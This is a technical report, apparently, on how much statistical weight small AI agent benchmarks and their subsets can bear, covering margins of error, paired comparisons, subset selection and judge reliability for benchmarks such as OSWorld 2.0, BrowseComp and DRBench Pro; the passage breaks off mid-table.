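The average share of criteria met can separate agents that the success rate can't. GPT-5.4 met 55.4% of criteria and Sonnet 4.6 met 49.8%, a gap of 5.6 points, compared with 2.5 points on success rate. The paired margin on the average is roughly ±5 to ±6 points, so this gap is borderline, while the gap in success rates is well inside its margin. However, someone who needs a finished spreadsheet may not care that one agent met more of the criteria on tasks it failed.

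Even when criteria are counted instead of queries, a subset of Odysseys can be too small to detect an improvement. *WebAnything* (2026) compares a model before and after extra training on 44 easy Odysseys queries with 208 criteria. The model met 41 criteria before training and 54 after, a gain of 6.3 points. This would be within the margin for separate samples (±8.0) even if all 208 criteria were independent. If criteria within a query have a correlation of 0.5, the 208 are equivalent to about 73 independent criteria, and the margin for a paired comparison is about ±10. The gain is smaller than either margin, so these queries are too few to establish whether the extra training helped.

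### How far the judge agrees with people

People graded 120 of Opus 4.6's attempts. The judge, which checks one criterion at a time, agreed with them on whether an attempt was a complete success 92.6% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.85 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A judge from Online Mind2Web that gives one verdict on the whole attempt agreed with people only 75.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.51.

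The 95% interval for the 92.6% is about 86% to 96%. The judge was also slightly lenient, passing about 8% more attempts than people did. It passed 97.0% of the attempts that people passed, but people passed only 90.1% of the attempts that it passed. If that leniency held across the benchmark, Opus 4.6's 44.5% would be about 41% with human grading.

It may not. The sample probably contains none of the 80 hard queries added later, because the draft had exactly 120 queries and people had graded all of Opus 4.6's attempts at them. The sample also covers only one agent, and a judge may grade other agents differently, as the ProfBench comparison showed. Terminal scaffolds are a particular concern because they take screenshots only when the agent asks for one. On Online Mind2Web, Lu, Lee and colleagues had to prompt the agent to save screenshots for the judge. Agreement measured on complete sets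 of screenshots may not carry over to the ones an agent chooses to take.

### OSWorld 2.0: half the queries, four times the checkpoints

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 queries that combine websites with desktop programs. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, and a new email changes the task partway through. The median query takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the queries, and two other people checked each one by completing it in full.

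The websites are copies on the project's own servers, so they don't change or block agents. Odysseys has no such protection, and its judge counts a blocked agent as a failure. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses 38 Odysseys queries, dropped another 12 candidates because their sites blocked automated access or didn't load.

Attempts on OSWorld 2.0 can run to 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per query, or $7,800 for a full evaluation, more than fifteen times the maximum for Opus 4.6 on Odysseys. Running 200 queries would have cost about $14,500. These prices are a good reason to keep a benchmark near 100 queries.

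Each query has an average of 27 checkpoints, which serve as criteria and give partial credit. There are 2,943 checkpoints in all, more than twice the number of criteria in Odysseys. But with a correlation of 0.5, their effective size is about 208, compared with 345 for Odysseys, because they come from fewer queries.

*OSWorld 2.0* sometimes draws stronger conclusions about individual models than its 108 queries support. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of queries and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, a difference that *OSWorld 2.0* attributes to Claude's ability to turn partial progress into finished tasks. That difference is about eight queries, and the paired margin of error is about as large. *OSWorld 2.0* also describes Claude Opus 4.7 as better than GPT-5.5 at knowing when to ask the user, with partial scores of 52.0% and 43.1%, but only six queries test this. If scores on single queries had a standard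 deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for six queries would be at least ±20 points.

The effect of the step cap is much clearer. The partial scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), and the full-evaluation costs come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

| Step cap | GPT-5.5 score | Opus 4.7 score | GPT-5.5 cost | Opus 4.7 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 46.7% | 20.3% | $1,880 | $1,030 |
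| 300 | 49.5% | 39.8% | $2,750 | $2,470 |
| 500 | 49.5% | 49.1% | $2,750 | $3,870 |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 26 points with the lowest step cap and by almost nothing with the highest. GPT-5.5 can take several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 took one at a time in these runs. A team that capped attempts at 150 steps to save money would have found a large difference in ability that nearly disappears when both agents have enough steps to finish.

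Scores have risen quickly since the paper appeared in June 2026. In early December, Claude Opus 5 was first on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, completing 44.33% of queries with a partial score of 77.67%. The same model at the same effort setting also appears further down with 31.43%, and the gap is not explained. The 13-point gap is larger than the sampling error for 108 queries (±9.4 points), and two runs on the same queries should differ by even less, so something else about the tests probably differed.

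One possibility is that they used different queries. No whole number of successes out of 108 comes to 44.33%, but 43 out of 97 does. If 11 queries were missing, the score on the full set could be anywhere from 39.8% to 50%. Other published results definitely use altered sets. Lu, Lee and colleagues left out three queries that their setup couldn't run. According to Steel, a site that tracks agent scores, Claude Fable 5.1's partial score of 77.9% came from modified tasks and grading, and GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% came from the offline subset. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports that this subset has 82 of the 108 queries in the August 2026 release.

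## BrowseComp: cutting 1,266 questions to 60, 185 or 200

The benchmarks described so far are small largely because each query took so long to write. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are already written, so anyone using them pays only to run agents and grade short answers. To write a question, OpenAI's contributors picked an answer and then listed facts that together fit nothing else. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and someone whose father spent over thirty years in law enforcement.

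Running the full set is still expensive. *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that averaged about 218 turns per question, or roughly 276,000 turns for all 1,266. Many teams therefore run only part of the benchmark. Some have checked their subset against the full set, which someone who has written only 100 queries can't do.

### Sixty questions and three scores of zero

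In *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) made BrowseComp-Small for academic labs that can't afford the full benchmark. They selected 120 questions with a similar mix of topics, used 60 to develop their agent, and kept the other 60 for testing.

They chose 120 questions to stay close to the size of two other benchmarks, Deep Research Bench with 89 queries and Mind2Web 2 with 130. This is a weak reason, because Mind2Web 2 needed 7.7 hours of labour per query, while BrowseComp's questions were already written. The test set also has only 60 questions, half the stated size. Their agent took about 200 seconds per question, so running all 1,266 would have taken about 70 hours one after another, or less in parallel.

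The test compared an existing open-source agent, Open Deep Research (ODR), with an improved version, ODR+, and two commercial products.

| System | Solved out of 60 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| ODR | 0 | 0% to 6.0% |
| Claude's research agent | 0 | 0% to 6.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0% to 6.0% |
| ODR+ | 6 | 4.7% to 20.1% |

The intervals overlap slightly, but the agents faced the same questions, so a paired test is more appropriate. It usually requires results for each question. Here the totals are enough, because an agent that solved nothing can't have solved anything that ODR+ missed. All six disagreements favour ODR+, and six fair coin tosses would all land the same way with probability

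2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%

The lead over ODR is therefore only just significant at the 5% level. A simple correction for comparing ODR+ with three systems raises the probability to 9.4%.

The scores of zero are less informative because, by the rule of three, each system's true rate could be as high as 5%. An agent that solves 2% of such questions would score zero on 60 of them about 30% of the time. The test therefore can't rank the three systems that scored zero, or show that any of them is incapable of solving these questions.

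The zeros may partly reflect how the agents formatted their answers. BrowseComp's grading expects a short, exact answer, but Allabadi and colleagues noticed that the commercial agents often wrote long reports. When the researchers removed the part of ODR+ that puts its answer in the required format, ODR+ solved none of 20 questions. Running more questions wouldn't show how much formatting contributed to the zeros.

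Those 20 questions came from an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The complete ODR+ solved five of them, and the three reduced versions solved none, one and one. Allabadi and colleagues conclude that all three components helped. They may be right, but none of the differences reaches the 5% level, since even five to zero has a 6.25% probability under the coin-toss test.

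ODR+ also scored unusually high on the 20 questions, at 25%. It had solved six of the 60 test questions, and a random 20 would include at least five of those six only about 1.3% of the time. If the ablation used a fresh run, ODR+ may have solved different questions in it. Either way, 25% is probably too high a baseline.

### Choosing 185 questions by matching past scores

Ma and colleagues needed a cheaper test for comparing versions of their agent during training. They built BrowseComp-Lite-185 as follows:

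1. Put all 1,266 questions in a random order and keep that order fixed.
2. Take the first K questions as a candidate subset.
3. For each past evaluation on the full benchmark, compare the score on those K questions with the score on all 1,266.
4. Find the smallest K for which every past evaluation is within a chosen tolerance.

They had nine past evaluations from several models and training checkpoints. Five used one attempt per question, and four used the best of five attempts. The last column of the table, calculated here for comparison, shows how many questions a random subset needs for its score to be within the tolerance 95% of the time, for an agent that scores 50%.

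| Tolerance (points) | K for the five single-attempt runs | K for the four best-of-five runs | Needed for 95% of random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | 785 | 1,119 |
| 2 | 230 | 695 | 829 |
| 3 | 185 | 650 | 579 |
| 4 | not given | 190 | 407 |
| 5 | not given | 185 | 295 |

They chose 185, which kept the single-attempt runs within three points of their full scores and the best-of-five runs within five.

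The last column comes from a version of the standard error for a sample drawn from a finite set. If K questions come at random from a benchmark of N, the difference between the subset score and the full score has

SE = √(p(1 − p)/K × (1 − K/N))

The second factor shrinks as the subset grows and reaches zero when K equals N. For 185 of 1,266 questions and a score of 50%, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the 95% margin is ±6.7 points. The score on a random subset of this size would differ from the score on all 1,266 questions by more than three points about 38% of the time.

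Matching five past runs improves on those odds, but by less than it might seem. Agents tend to find the same questions hard, so if the subset happens to suit one agent it will probably suit the others too. The five matches are therefore partly the same piece of luck. How much they reveal about a new agent depends on the correlation r between agents' results on individual questions. If k past runs all matched the full score exactly, the standard error for a new run would fall to

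3.4 × √(1 − kr²/(1 + (k − 1)r))

Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies that r is about 0.5. With five past runs, this gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so the estimate for a new run would still be off by more than three points about a quarter of the time. The estimate should be more accurate for a new checkpoint of a model already among the five, because its results will correlate more strongly with theirs. It may be less accurate for an unrelated agent.

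The best-of-five column is another reason for caution. Extra attempts per question shouldn't increase the number of questions needed, yet a one-point tolerance requires 785 questions for these runs, compared with 345 for single attempts. Just below 650 questions, at least one best-of-five run was still more than three points from its full score, which is over two standard errors at a score of 50%. The most likely explanation is that the early questions in this random order are unrepresentative for those runs, so another order could give quite different numbers.

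Two simple changes would improve the method. One is to repeat it with many random orders and report how often each subset size stays within the tolerance. The other is to choose the size using some of the past runs and check it on the rest. Even without past runs, the formula would give a reasonable estimate of the error.

In defence of the 185 questions, Ma and colleagues use them mainly to compare versions of one agent. If the subset is slightly easy for every version, the differences between versions hardly change. Averaged over three runs, the main results were:

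| Version of the agent | Score on the 185 questions |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation only | 60.4% |
| Then reinforcement learning on every segment of an attempt | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the last segment only | 65.2% |
| Last version, with its history summarised automatically near the context limit | 55.0% |

The margin of error for the difference between two of these versions is roughly ±6 points. The version that scored 65.2% is clearly better than those that scored 51.7% and 55.0%. Its 4.8-point lead over the imitation-only version is within the margin of error, although it also led on a separate benchmark, WideSearch.

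The final agent scored 72.8% on all 1,266 questions and 65.2% on the subset. The subset tests ran without the step in which the agent checks its own answer, so the gap doesn't show that the subset is harder.

### One close match at 200 questions

WebWalkerQA tests whether agents can find information by following links within websites. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated their agents on a random 200 of its 680 questions. To test whether 200 were enough, they ran one agent on all 680. It scored 69.26%, compared with 68.50% on the subset, which they write "confirms" that 200 random questions give a reliable estimate.

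The closeness of the two scores doesn't confirm much. By the same formula, the subset score has a standard error of 2.7 points around the full score, or a 95% margin of ±5.4. A random subset would come at least this close about 28% of the time, and a four-point gap would have been just as compatible with sound sampling. The better evidence for the subset is that Zhang and colleagues drew it at random, since the ±5.4 margin depends on random sampling.

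Whether ±5.4 points is good enough depends on the comparison. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their agent scores 68.5%, two points above the best competing result they list, MemoBrain's 66.5%. They took competitors' scores from the original papers, and many teams draw their own random subset of 200 questions. If two teams drew different subsets, their comparison isn't paired, and the estimated gap between their scores on all 1,266 questions has a margin of about ±7.7 points. Publishing the list of selected questions would let later teams use the same ones.

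A sample of 200 questions is enough to detect larger gaps. On 200 random BrowseComp questions, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored 25.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, and WebExplorer scored 12.2% with the same model. Even if the two agents were tested on different subsets, sampling error is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 13 points.

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results on complete benchmarks and uses smaller subsets only for ablations. It draws 130 questions at random from each of BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge). For BrowseComp, this cuts the cost of an ablation by about 90% and estimates the full-benchmark score with a margin of ±8.1 points when that score is 50%. The WideSearch subset is the 100 English questions out of 200 rather than a random sample, so a sampling formula can't be used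 to estimate how an agent would do on the rest.

A margin of eight points is narrow enough to show whether a training stage makes a large difference, but too wide for explaining small changes. Xie and colleagues report that reinforcement learning slightly lowered their model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam (130 questions) and GAIA (103 questions), and suggest that it weakened the model's general reasoning. They may be right, but with so few questions, a slight drop on either test could easily be chance.

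### Keeping the questions that two models missed

BrowseComp has become much easier for the best models. OpenAI's own research agent reached 51.5% in 2025. As of September 2026, the scores that Ma and colleagues list are:

| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4% |

Kimi K3 leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.4 points, or about five questions. The margin of error on each score is ±1.6 points, so even the full benchmark is too small to show which is better. Smaller subsets make the problem worse, because a comparison between strong agents depends almost entirely on the questions they miss. An agent that scores 91% misses about 114 of the 1,266 questions, but only about 17 of 185 and five of 60.

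One response is to keep only hard questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, did this with BrowseComp-Plus, the version in which agents search a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus was already a selective subset. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question together with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. They then dropped questions in three stages:

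| Reason for dropping questions | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| o3 supplied no usable evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| A cited page couldn't be downloaded | 137 | 1,005 |
| The question failed human checking | 175 | 830 |

Fourteen students spent over 400 hours on the checking, including time spent searching for missing evidence themselves. The selection favours questions whose evidence o3 could find when given the answer. The 830 questions are therefore not a random sample of BrowseComp, and a score on them doesn't estimate a score on all 1,266.

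Li and colleagues found that current models scored so high on the 830 questions that differences between them didn't show. Using published answers from o3 and GPT-5, they kept only the questions that both models had answered wrongly and on which o3 had searched at least 30 times. This left 174 questions, about a fifth of the set.

The selection makes any comparison with o3 or GPT-5 unfair. Suppose two equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 200 questions. Agent A fails about 100, and those questions become the hard subset. Agent A's recorded score on the subset is zero, while agent B solves about half of it. If agent A tried again, it would also solve about half, because its zero came from the same attempts that were used to choose the questions.

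Real agents have more trouble with some questions than others, so o3 and GPT-5 probably would do poorly on these 174 in a second attempt, but not as poorly as zero. A related model may also share some of their weaknesses. (Choosing questions by their pass rate across many agents would depend less on two particular models.)

The main comparison by Li and colleagues keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold, so none of this affects it. The hard subset separated the scaffolds much more clearly with one of their two models than with the other. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the four standard scaffolds scored between 19.0% and 60.1%. The questions had been hard for the leading models of 2025, but a year later they were no longer hard for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small model. With that model, the scaffolds scored between 82.2% and 89.1%, again close to the ceiling.

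### Tuning to a small public set

Li and colleagues also illustrate why developers hold questions back. Their method uses an agent's failed and successful attempts to rewrite the rules for what the scaffold keeps in the model's context. They tuned on 76 of the 174 questions and reserved the other 98 for evaluation. The table compares the original scaffold with the version after two rounds of tuning.

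| Model | 76 tuning questions | 98 reserved questions | All 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 → 70 | 81 → 84 | 143 → 154 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27 → 33 | 39 → 40 | 66 → 73 |

After tuning, the two models together solved 18 more questions, 14 of which had been used for tuning. Li and colleagues emphasise the scores on all 174 questions, which rose by 6.3 and 4.0 points. On the 98 reserved questions, the gains were 3.1 and 1.0 points, or three questions and one. Gains that small can't be significant on 98 questions, so they don't establish that the tuning helped, though it may have.

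A team can tune to a small set without any automatic method, simply by trying several versions and keeping the best. Suppose it tries ten versions that are in fact equally good, each with a true score near 50%. One of them will come out on top by luck. Under Wang's rule of thumb, its score will be too high by about this much on average:

| Questions used to choose the winner | Average inflation of its score |
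|---|---|
| 60 | 7.0 points |
| 185 | 4.0 points |
| 1,266 | 1.5 points |

This is why Allabadi and colleagues kept their development and test questions apart. ODR+ solved 12 of the 60 development questions and six of the 60 test questions. They mention overfitting as a possible cause of the drop and rightly leave the matter open. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of ±12.7 points, so the result is compatible with either no overfitting or a great deal of it.

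Their separation was still worthwhile, because without it they would have reported 20% instead of 10%. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that many agent benchmarks have inadequate held-back sets or none, and that developers can unintentionally exploit shortcuts. They argue that what to hold back depends on how general the agent is supposed to be. ODR+ was designed specifically for BrowseComp questions, so finding out whether it is any good at other research would take a different benchmark rather than 60 more questions of the same type.

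Keeping the test questions private gives stronger protection than asking developers not to tune on them, but somebody then has to run or grade every submission, and outsiders can't look for faulty questions. It can also leave other evaluators with too few questions, as happened to HAL with AssistantBench's 33 public questions.

For a large public benchmark, it is cheaper to tune on a small random subset and run the rest once at the end. Ma and colleagues nearly do this, developing on 185 questions and reporting a final score on all 1,266. The 185 are about 15% of the total, so even if tuning inflated the score on them by four points, the final score would rise by only about 0.6 points. Reporting the other 1,081 separately would remove that inflation, and the margin of error at a score of 50% would be ±3.0 points instead of ±2.8.

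## DRBench Pro: testing benchmark size before fixing it

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, tested the size of their benchmark before settling on it, whereas the BrowseComp subsets were cut from an existing benchmark. They built 720 cases (their word for queries), ran three research agents on all of them, and kept 144. Discarding the rest was practical because a language model had done nearly all the writing.

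### From Wikipedia links to cases

DRBench Pro asks agents for long research reports and measures how much of the relevant knowledge each report covers. It has 24 domains, such as health, finance and travel. Each domain has several root topics, which are Wikipedia articles with enough links to build on. Claude Opus 4.8 makes the selections and does the writing in four steps:

1. It follows links outward from the root for three steps, keeping 50 linked articles at the first step and up to five for each article after that. This gives a tree of about 1,500 links.
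2. It picks three groups of ten branches, where a branch is one first-step article and everything below it. Each group becomes a case.
3. It writes a query about the root topic for each case, without naming the articles in the branches.
4. It turns every link in the group into a criterion.

One root topic is the roguelike, a video game genre. A chain of links leads from there to the game Rogue, then to the programmer Ken Arnold, then to the software library curses. The criterion drawn from the last link is that the report must say Arnold wrote the first curses library.

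The average case has 306 criteria, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether the report meets each one. The criteria don't count equally. For breadth, a link with others below it scores

B = 0.6 × (1 if covered, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × average B of the links below

The first-step link therefore makes up 60% of its branch's score, the second-step links 24% and the third-step links 16%. Ten of the 306 criteria account for 60% of a report's breadth score. Even if all the criteria were independent, the breadth score would be only about as precise as an average of 27 equally weighted criteria, which is close to the number a ResearchRubrics query has.

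Depth rewards a report for following chains of links, and gives less credit for a fact when the link leading to it is missing. The overall score of a case is √(breadth × depth). A report that met only the ten first-step criteria would get 60% for breadth, 25% for depth and 39% overall. That seems generous, but three experts per case also rated 72 reports, and the weighted score ordered the reports more like the experts did than the plain share of criteria met. Its average Kendall's τ with their ratings was 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the plain share. (Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.)

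### Twenty samples at each size

The full pool had ten roots in each of 24 domains and three cases per root, for a total of 720 cases. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research and Alibaba's Qwen Deep Research answered all of them. To simulate a smaller benchmark, Huang and colleagues picked k roots from every domain and kept all three cases for each. They drew 20 samples for each k from 1 to 5 and compared each system's score on the sample with its score on all 720 cases, which gave 60 comparisons at each size. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows what sampling theory predicts from the first row.

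| Roots per domain (k) | Cases | Mean error, in points | Scores within 2 points | Predicted mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1.48 | 75.0% | |
| 2 | 144 | 0.77 | 96.7% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 216 | 0.57 | 98.3% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.46 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 360 | 0.35 | 100% | 0.49 |

Huang and colleagues stopped at 144 cases because the error had nearly halved, 58 of the 60 scores were within two points, and the three systems ranked correctly in all 20 samples. They considered the further gains modest, since using 216 cases, 50% more, would have cut the error by another 0.2 points. They don't mention setting a precision target in advance.

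Taking the same number of roots from every domain, called stratified sampling, prevents a sample from being too easy or too hard because one domain is overrepresented. Difficulty varies by domain, with the average agent covering 54% in software development and 29% in the industrial domain. A rough calculation from the published domain scores suggests that stratifying cuts the standard error by a quarter. Achieving the same reduction without stratifying would take about 70% more cases. Huang and colleagues were also right to draw whole roots, because three cases built from one article are unlikely to be independent.

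If k of the ten roots in each domain are drawn at random, the error is proportional to

√(1/k − 1/10)

Going from one root to two should therefore multiply the error by √(0.4/0.9), or two thirds, which gives 0.99 points. Without the 1/10, which corrects for the limited size of the pool, the prediction is 1.05. The observed fall to 0.77 is steeper, most likely by chance, because with only 20 samples each mean error is uncertain by about 20% to 30%. The other four rows are consistent with one another and imply an error of about 1.1 points for 72 cases, so the 20 samples of 72 probably had unusually large errors by chance. Thousands of samples would have removed this uncertainty at almost no cost, because the systems had already answered all the cases.

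The 1/10 also makes the larger samples look better than they are, because a subset that makes up much of its pool is bound to resemble it. In *Fewer Topics?*, Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues raise this problem with earlier studies of search-engine tests, which drew subsets from pools of only 50 to 87 topics.

For new roots of the same kind in the same domains, the 1/10 drops out. The pilot's results then imply a standard error of about 1.0 point for a 144-case score, or a 95% margin of ±2.0 points. That is still far narrower than the ±8 points of a pass-or-fail benchmark with 144 queries, partly because coverage scores vary less between cases than pass-or-fail results do.

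In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) examined how often a different set of topics of the same size would reverse a conclusion about search engines. Reversals were more common than they had expected. On DRBench Pro, one system's scores on two separate sets of 144 cases could easily differ by up to 2.8 points.

### Three systems that were easy to rank

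On the final 144 cases, o3 Deep Research scored 49.5%, Perplexity 46.1% and Qwen 35.2%. The gaps of 3.4 and 10.9 points are large enough that a random sample of 144 cases would put the three agents in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. Twenty correct orderings are therefore expected, and they provide little evidence that agents with closer scores would also be ordered correctly.

Huang and colleagues later tested 13 more agents, bringing the total to 16. Twelve of the 120 pairs are within one point of each other, and the agents in sixth to tenth place are all within 1.3 points. If two agents were half a point apart on the full pool, about a third of 144-case samples would rank them in the opposite order.

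A supplementary experiment in the same paper gives the scores of all 16 agents on 24 of the 144 cases. On those cases, six of the 12 close pairs changed order, compared with two of the other 108. Twenty-four cases are far fewer than 144, but the contrast shows that a test with three well-separated systems can't establish how stable a close ranking is.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested a larger set of 25 agents. It drew random subsets of 40 tasks, balanced across eight skills, and compared the agents' rankings on these subsets with their ranking on all the tasks. The average τ was 0.88, so about 6% of pairs of agents, or 18 of 300, changed order.

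*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026), whose author isn't on the DRBench Pro team, replayed the results of finished benchmarks to find what share of the tasks was needed to tell which of two agents had won. A partial run was sufficient if it rarely gave the wrong winner, covered every group of tasks, and left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. That took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, which tests using apps, but 90% in SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing software. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was too little. The 20% that DRBench Pro kept therefore can't serve as a rule for other benchmarks.

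A better pilot would have been affordable. At the published prices, running MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2 and Sonar Reasoning Pro on all 720 cases and grading their reports would have cost about $730. Their scores were within 0.6 points of one another. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but adding several cheap agents would probably have produced some close pairs.

### Gaps are more precise than scores

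The pilot measured the error in each system's score, but most readers want to know the error in the gap between two systems. Testing both systems on the same cases reduces that error, because an easier set of cases tends to raise both scores. For example, 12 of the 16 agents scored higher on the 24 cases just mentioned than on the full 144.

The scores by domain allow a rough calculation. Treating the 24 domain scores as the sample, the standard error is 1.3 points for o3 Deep Research and 1.5 for Perplexity. The correlation r between their domain scores is 0.68. Miller gives the paired standard error in terms of this correlation:

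SE of the gap = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

This comes to 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 if the two systems had faced separate cases. The 3.4-point gap has a margin of ±2.2 when paired and ±3.8 otherwise, so pairing makes the difference between a significant lead and an inconclusive one. The gap is also more precise than either score. (The standard errors here are larger than the 1.0 point above because they treat the domains as a sample too.)

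Even with pairing, the benchmark can't separate the closest agents. Perplexity leads GLM 5.2 by 0.7 points, with a paired margin of ±2.4. If other pairs have similar margins, the benchmark can't separate about 20 of the 120 pairs. Narrowing the margin to 0.7 points would take roughly 1,600 cases and cost about $37,000 for 16 agents.

Claude Opus 5 clearly ranks first overall, with 57.0% to Grok 4.5's 51.0%, and it was ahead of Grok in all 24 domains. The evidence for rankings within single domains is much weaker. Huang and colleagues report that o3 Deep Research leads in literature, 3.6 points ahead of Claude, but that domain has only six cases, from two roots (the Hugo Award and New Journalism), and the margin of error on that gap is roughly ±9 points.

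### Topics the pool leaves out

Every sample in the pilot came from the same 720 cases, so the study can't detect a flaw they all share. The roots are English Wikipedia articles with many links, and a large share are historical. The two health roots are Ignaz Semmelweis and John Snow, both nineteenth-century doctors, and the two hardware roots are the Xerox Alto and the Cray-1, both computers from the 1970s. These roots don't test the kind of research someone needs to choose between current treatments or laptops.

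Equal numbers of roots per domain also give every domain the same weight, regardless of how many reports people ask for in each. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the final two roots from the ten in each domain, but the error estimates assume a random choice. How a subset is chosen can matter even when it is large. Roitero and colleagues deliberately searched for bad subsets and found one with about 500 of 1,153 search topics whose ranking of systems was unrelated to the full ranking.

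### What it cost

Huang and colleagues publish the cost of model calls for the final benchmark. The pilot column is an estimate from their unit prices.

| | Final version: 144 cases, 16 agents | Pilot: 720 cases, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Building the cases | $1,611 | $8,050 |
| Writing the reports | $1,069 | $2,080 |
| Judging the reports | $629 | $590 |
| Total | $3,309 | about $10,700 |

About $2,100 of the pilot's cost went to cases and reports that the final version kept. The other $8,600 paid for the 576 discarded cases. Dropping them saved about $4,700 on the 13 agents tested later and saves an average of about $425 for each new agent.

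Most of the $8,600 was avoidable. With two roots per domain, the differences between them already provide an estimate of the sampling error. If d is the difference between the average scores of a domain's two roots, then

SE = √(sum of d² over the 24 domains) / 48

A pilot with 144 cases and three systems would have cost about $2,100 and estimated the standard error to within about 30%, similar to the precision of the 20 samples. If the margin had been too wide, the team could have added roots until it was narrow enough.

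The bill also leaves out human labour. Huang and colleagues reviewed all 144 queries by hand, and ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 of the judge's decisions. Two people labelled each decision, and a third settled disagreements. Labelling every decision twice would take about 740 hours at six minutes each, the time Peng and colleagues needed per judgement. The work probably went much faster, since an annotator can read a report once and then judge it on about 300 criteria. But even a quarter of that time, at $40 an hour, would cost more than twice as much as the model calls for the final version.

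The judge's macro-F1 against the human labels was 0.893, but the 3,695 judgments come from only 12 reports. If the judge's errors within a report had a correlation of just 0.05, those judgments would carry as much information as about 230 independent ones. Twelve reports also can't include all 16 agents, so the check can't show whether the judge favours some of them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Google's Gemma models tend to overrate other Gemma models when grading by rubric. DRBench Pro uses a Google judge and tests two Google models. The risk may be smaller here, since the same study found less bias on more verifiable criteria.

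### Criteria without experts

Building a DRBench Pro case costs about $11, or under four cents per criterion, whereas each criterion in ResearchRubrics took over an hour of human work. DeepResearch Bench II falls between the two, at about two and a half minutes of expert review per criterion. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), its 9,430 criteria were extracted automatically from expert-written articles, and experts then spent over 400 hours reviewing and revising them by hand.

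Letting a model write the criteria can make grading less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. DRBench Pro avoids part of this problem because its model has to base each criterion on text from Wikipedia instead of inventing a standard of quality. The criteria are therefore likely to be factually sound, but they may not matter to the person asking. For example, o3's report on roguelikes failed a criterion about the seed values used to generate game worlds, which Huang and colleagues themselves call an optional extension. Claude's 57% therefore doesn't mean that its reports lacked 43% of what a reader would want.

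The scores also depend heavily on which model builds the benchmark. Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6 and tested four agents on both versions:

| Agent | Built by Claude Opus 4.8 | Built by Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% |

The order stayed the same, but every score fell by 12 to 18 points, many times the 0.77-point error measured in the pilot. Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, which could mean that Claude Opus 4.8 writes cases that suit its successor, but ten cases are too few to tell. Rebuilding all 48 roots with Kimi would test this properly and would cost about $1,600 at Claude's prices, less than a fifth of what the discarded cases cost.

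## Keeping only queries of middling difficulty: what can be cut without changing the ranking

The DRBench Pro team cut its pool without regard to how hard each case was. If many agents have already attempted a benchmark, their results can also guide the choice, because they show which queries separate stronger agents from weaker ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested running new agents only on the queries that 30% to 70% of past agents had passed. It used data from seven of HAL's benchmarks and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, covering 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations. Where enough queries fell in that range, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the benchmark's queries and kept the agents in nearly the same order. Predictions of an agent's score on the full benchmark were much less reliable.

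### Why middling queries separate agents

A query that every agent passes or every agent fails can't affect the ranking. If a share p of n agents pass, the query separates each agent that passed from each one that failed, for a total of n²p(1 − p) pairs. The number of pairs is largest when half the agents pass.

Here is an invented example with five queries and ten past agents:

| Query | Past agents that passed | p(1 − p) | Pairs separated |
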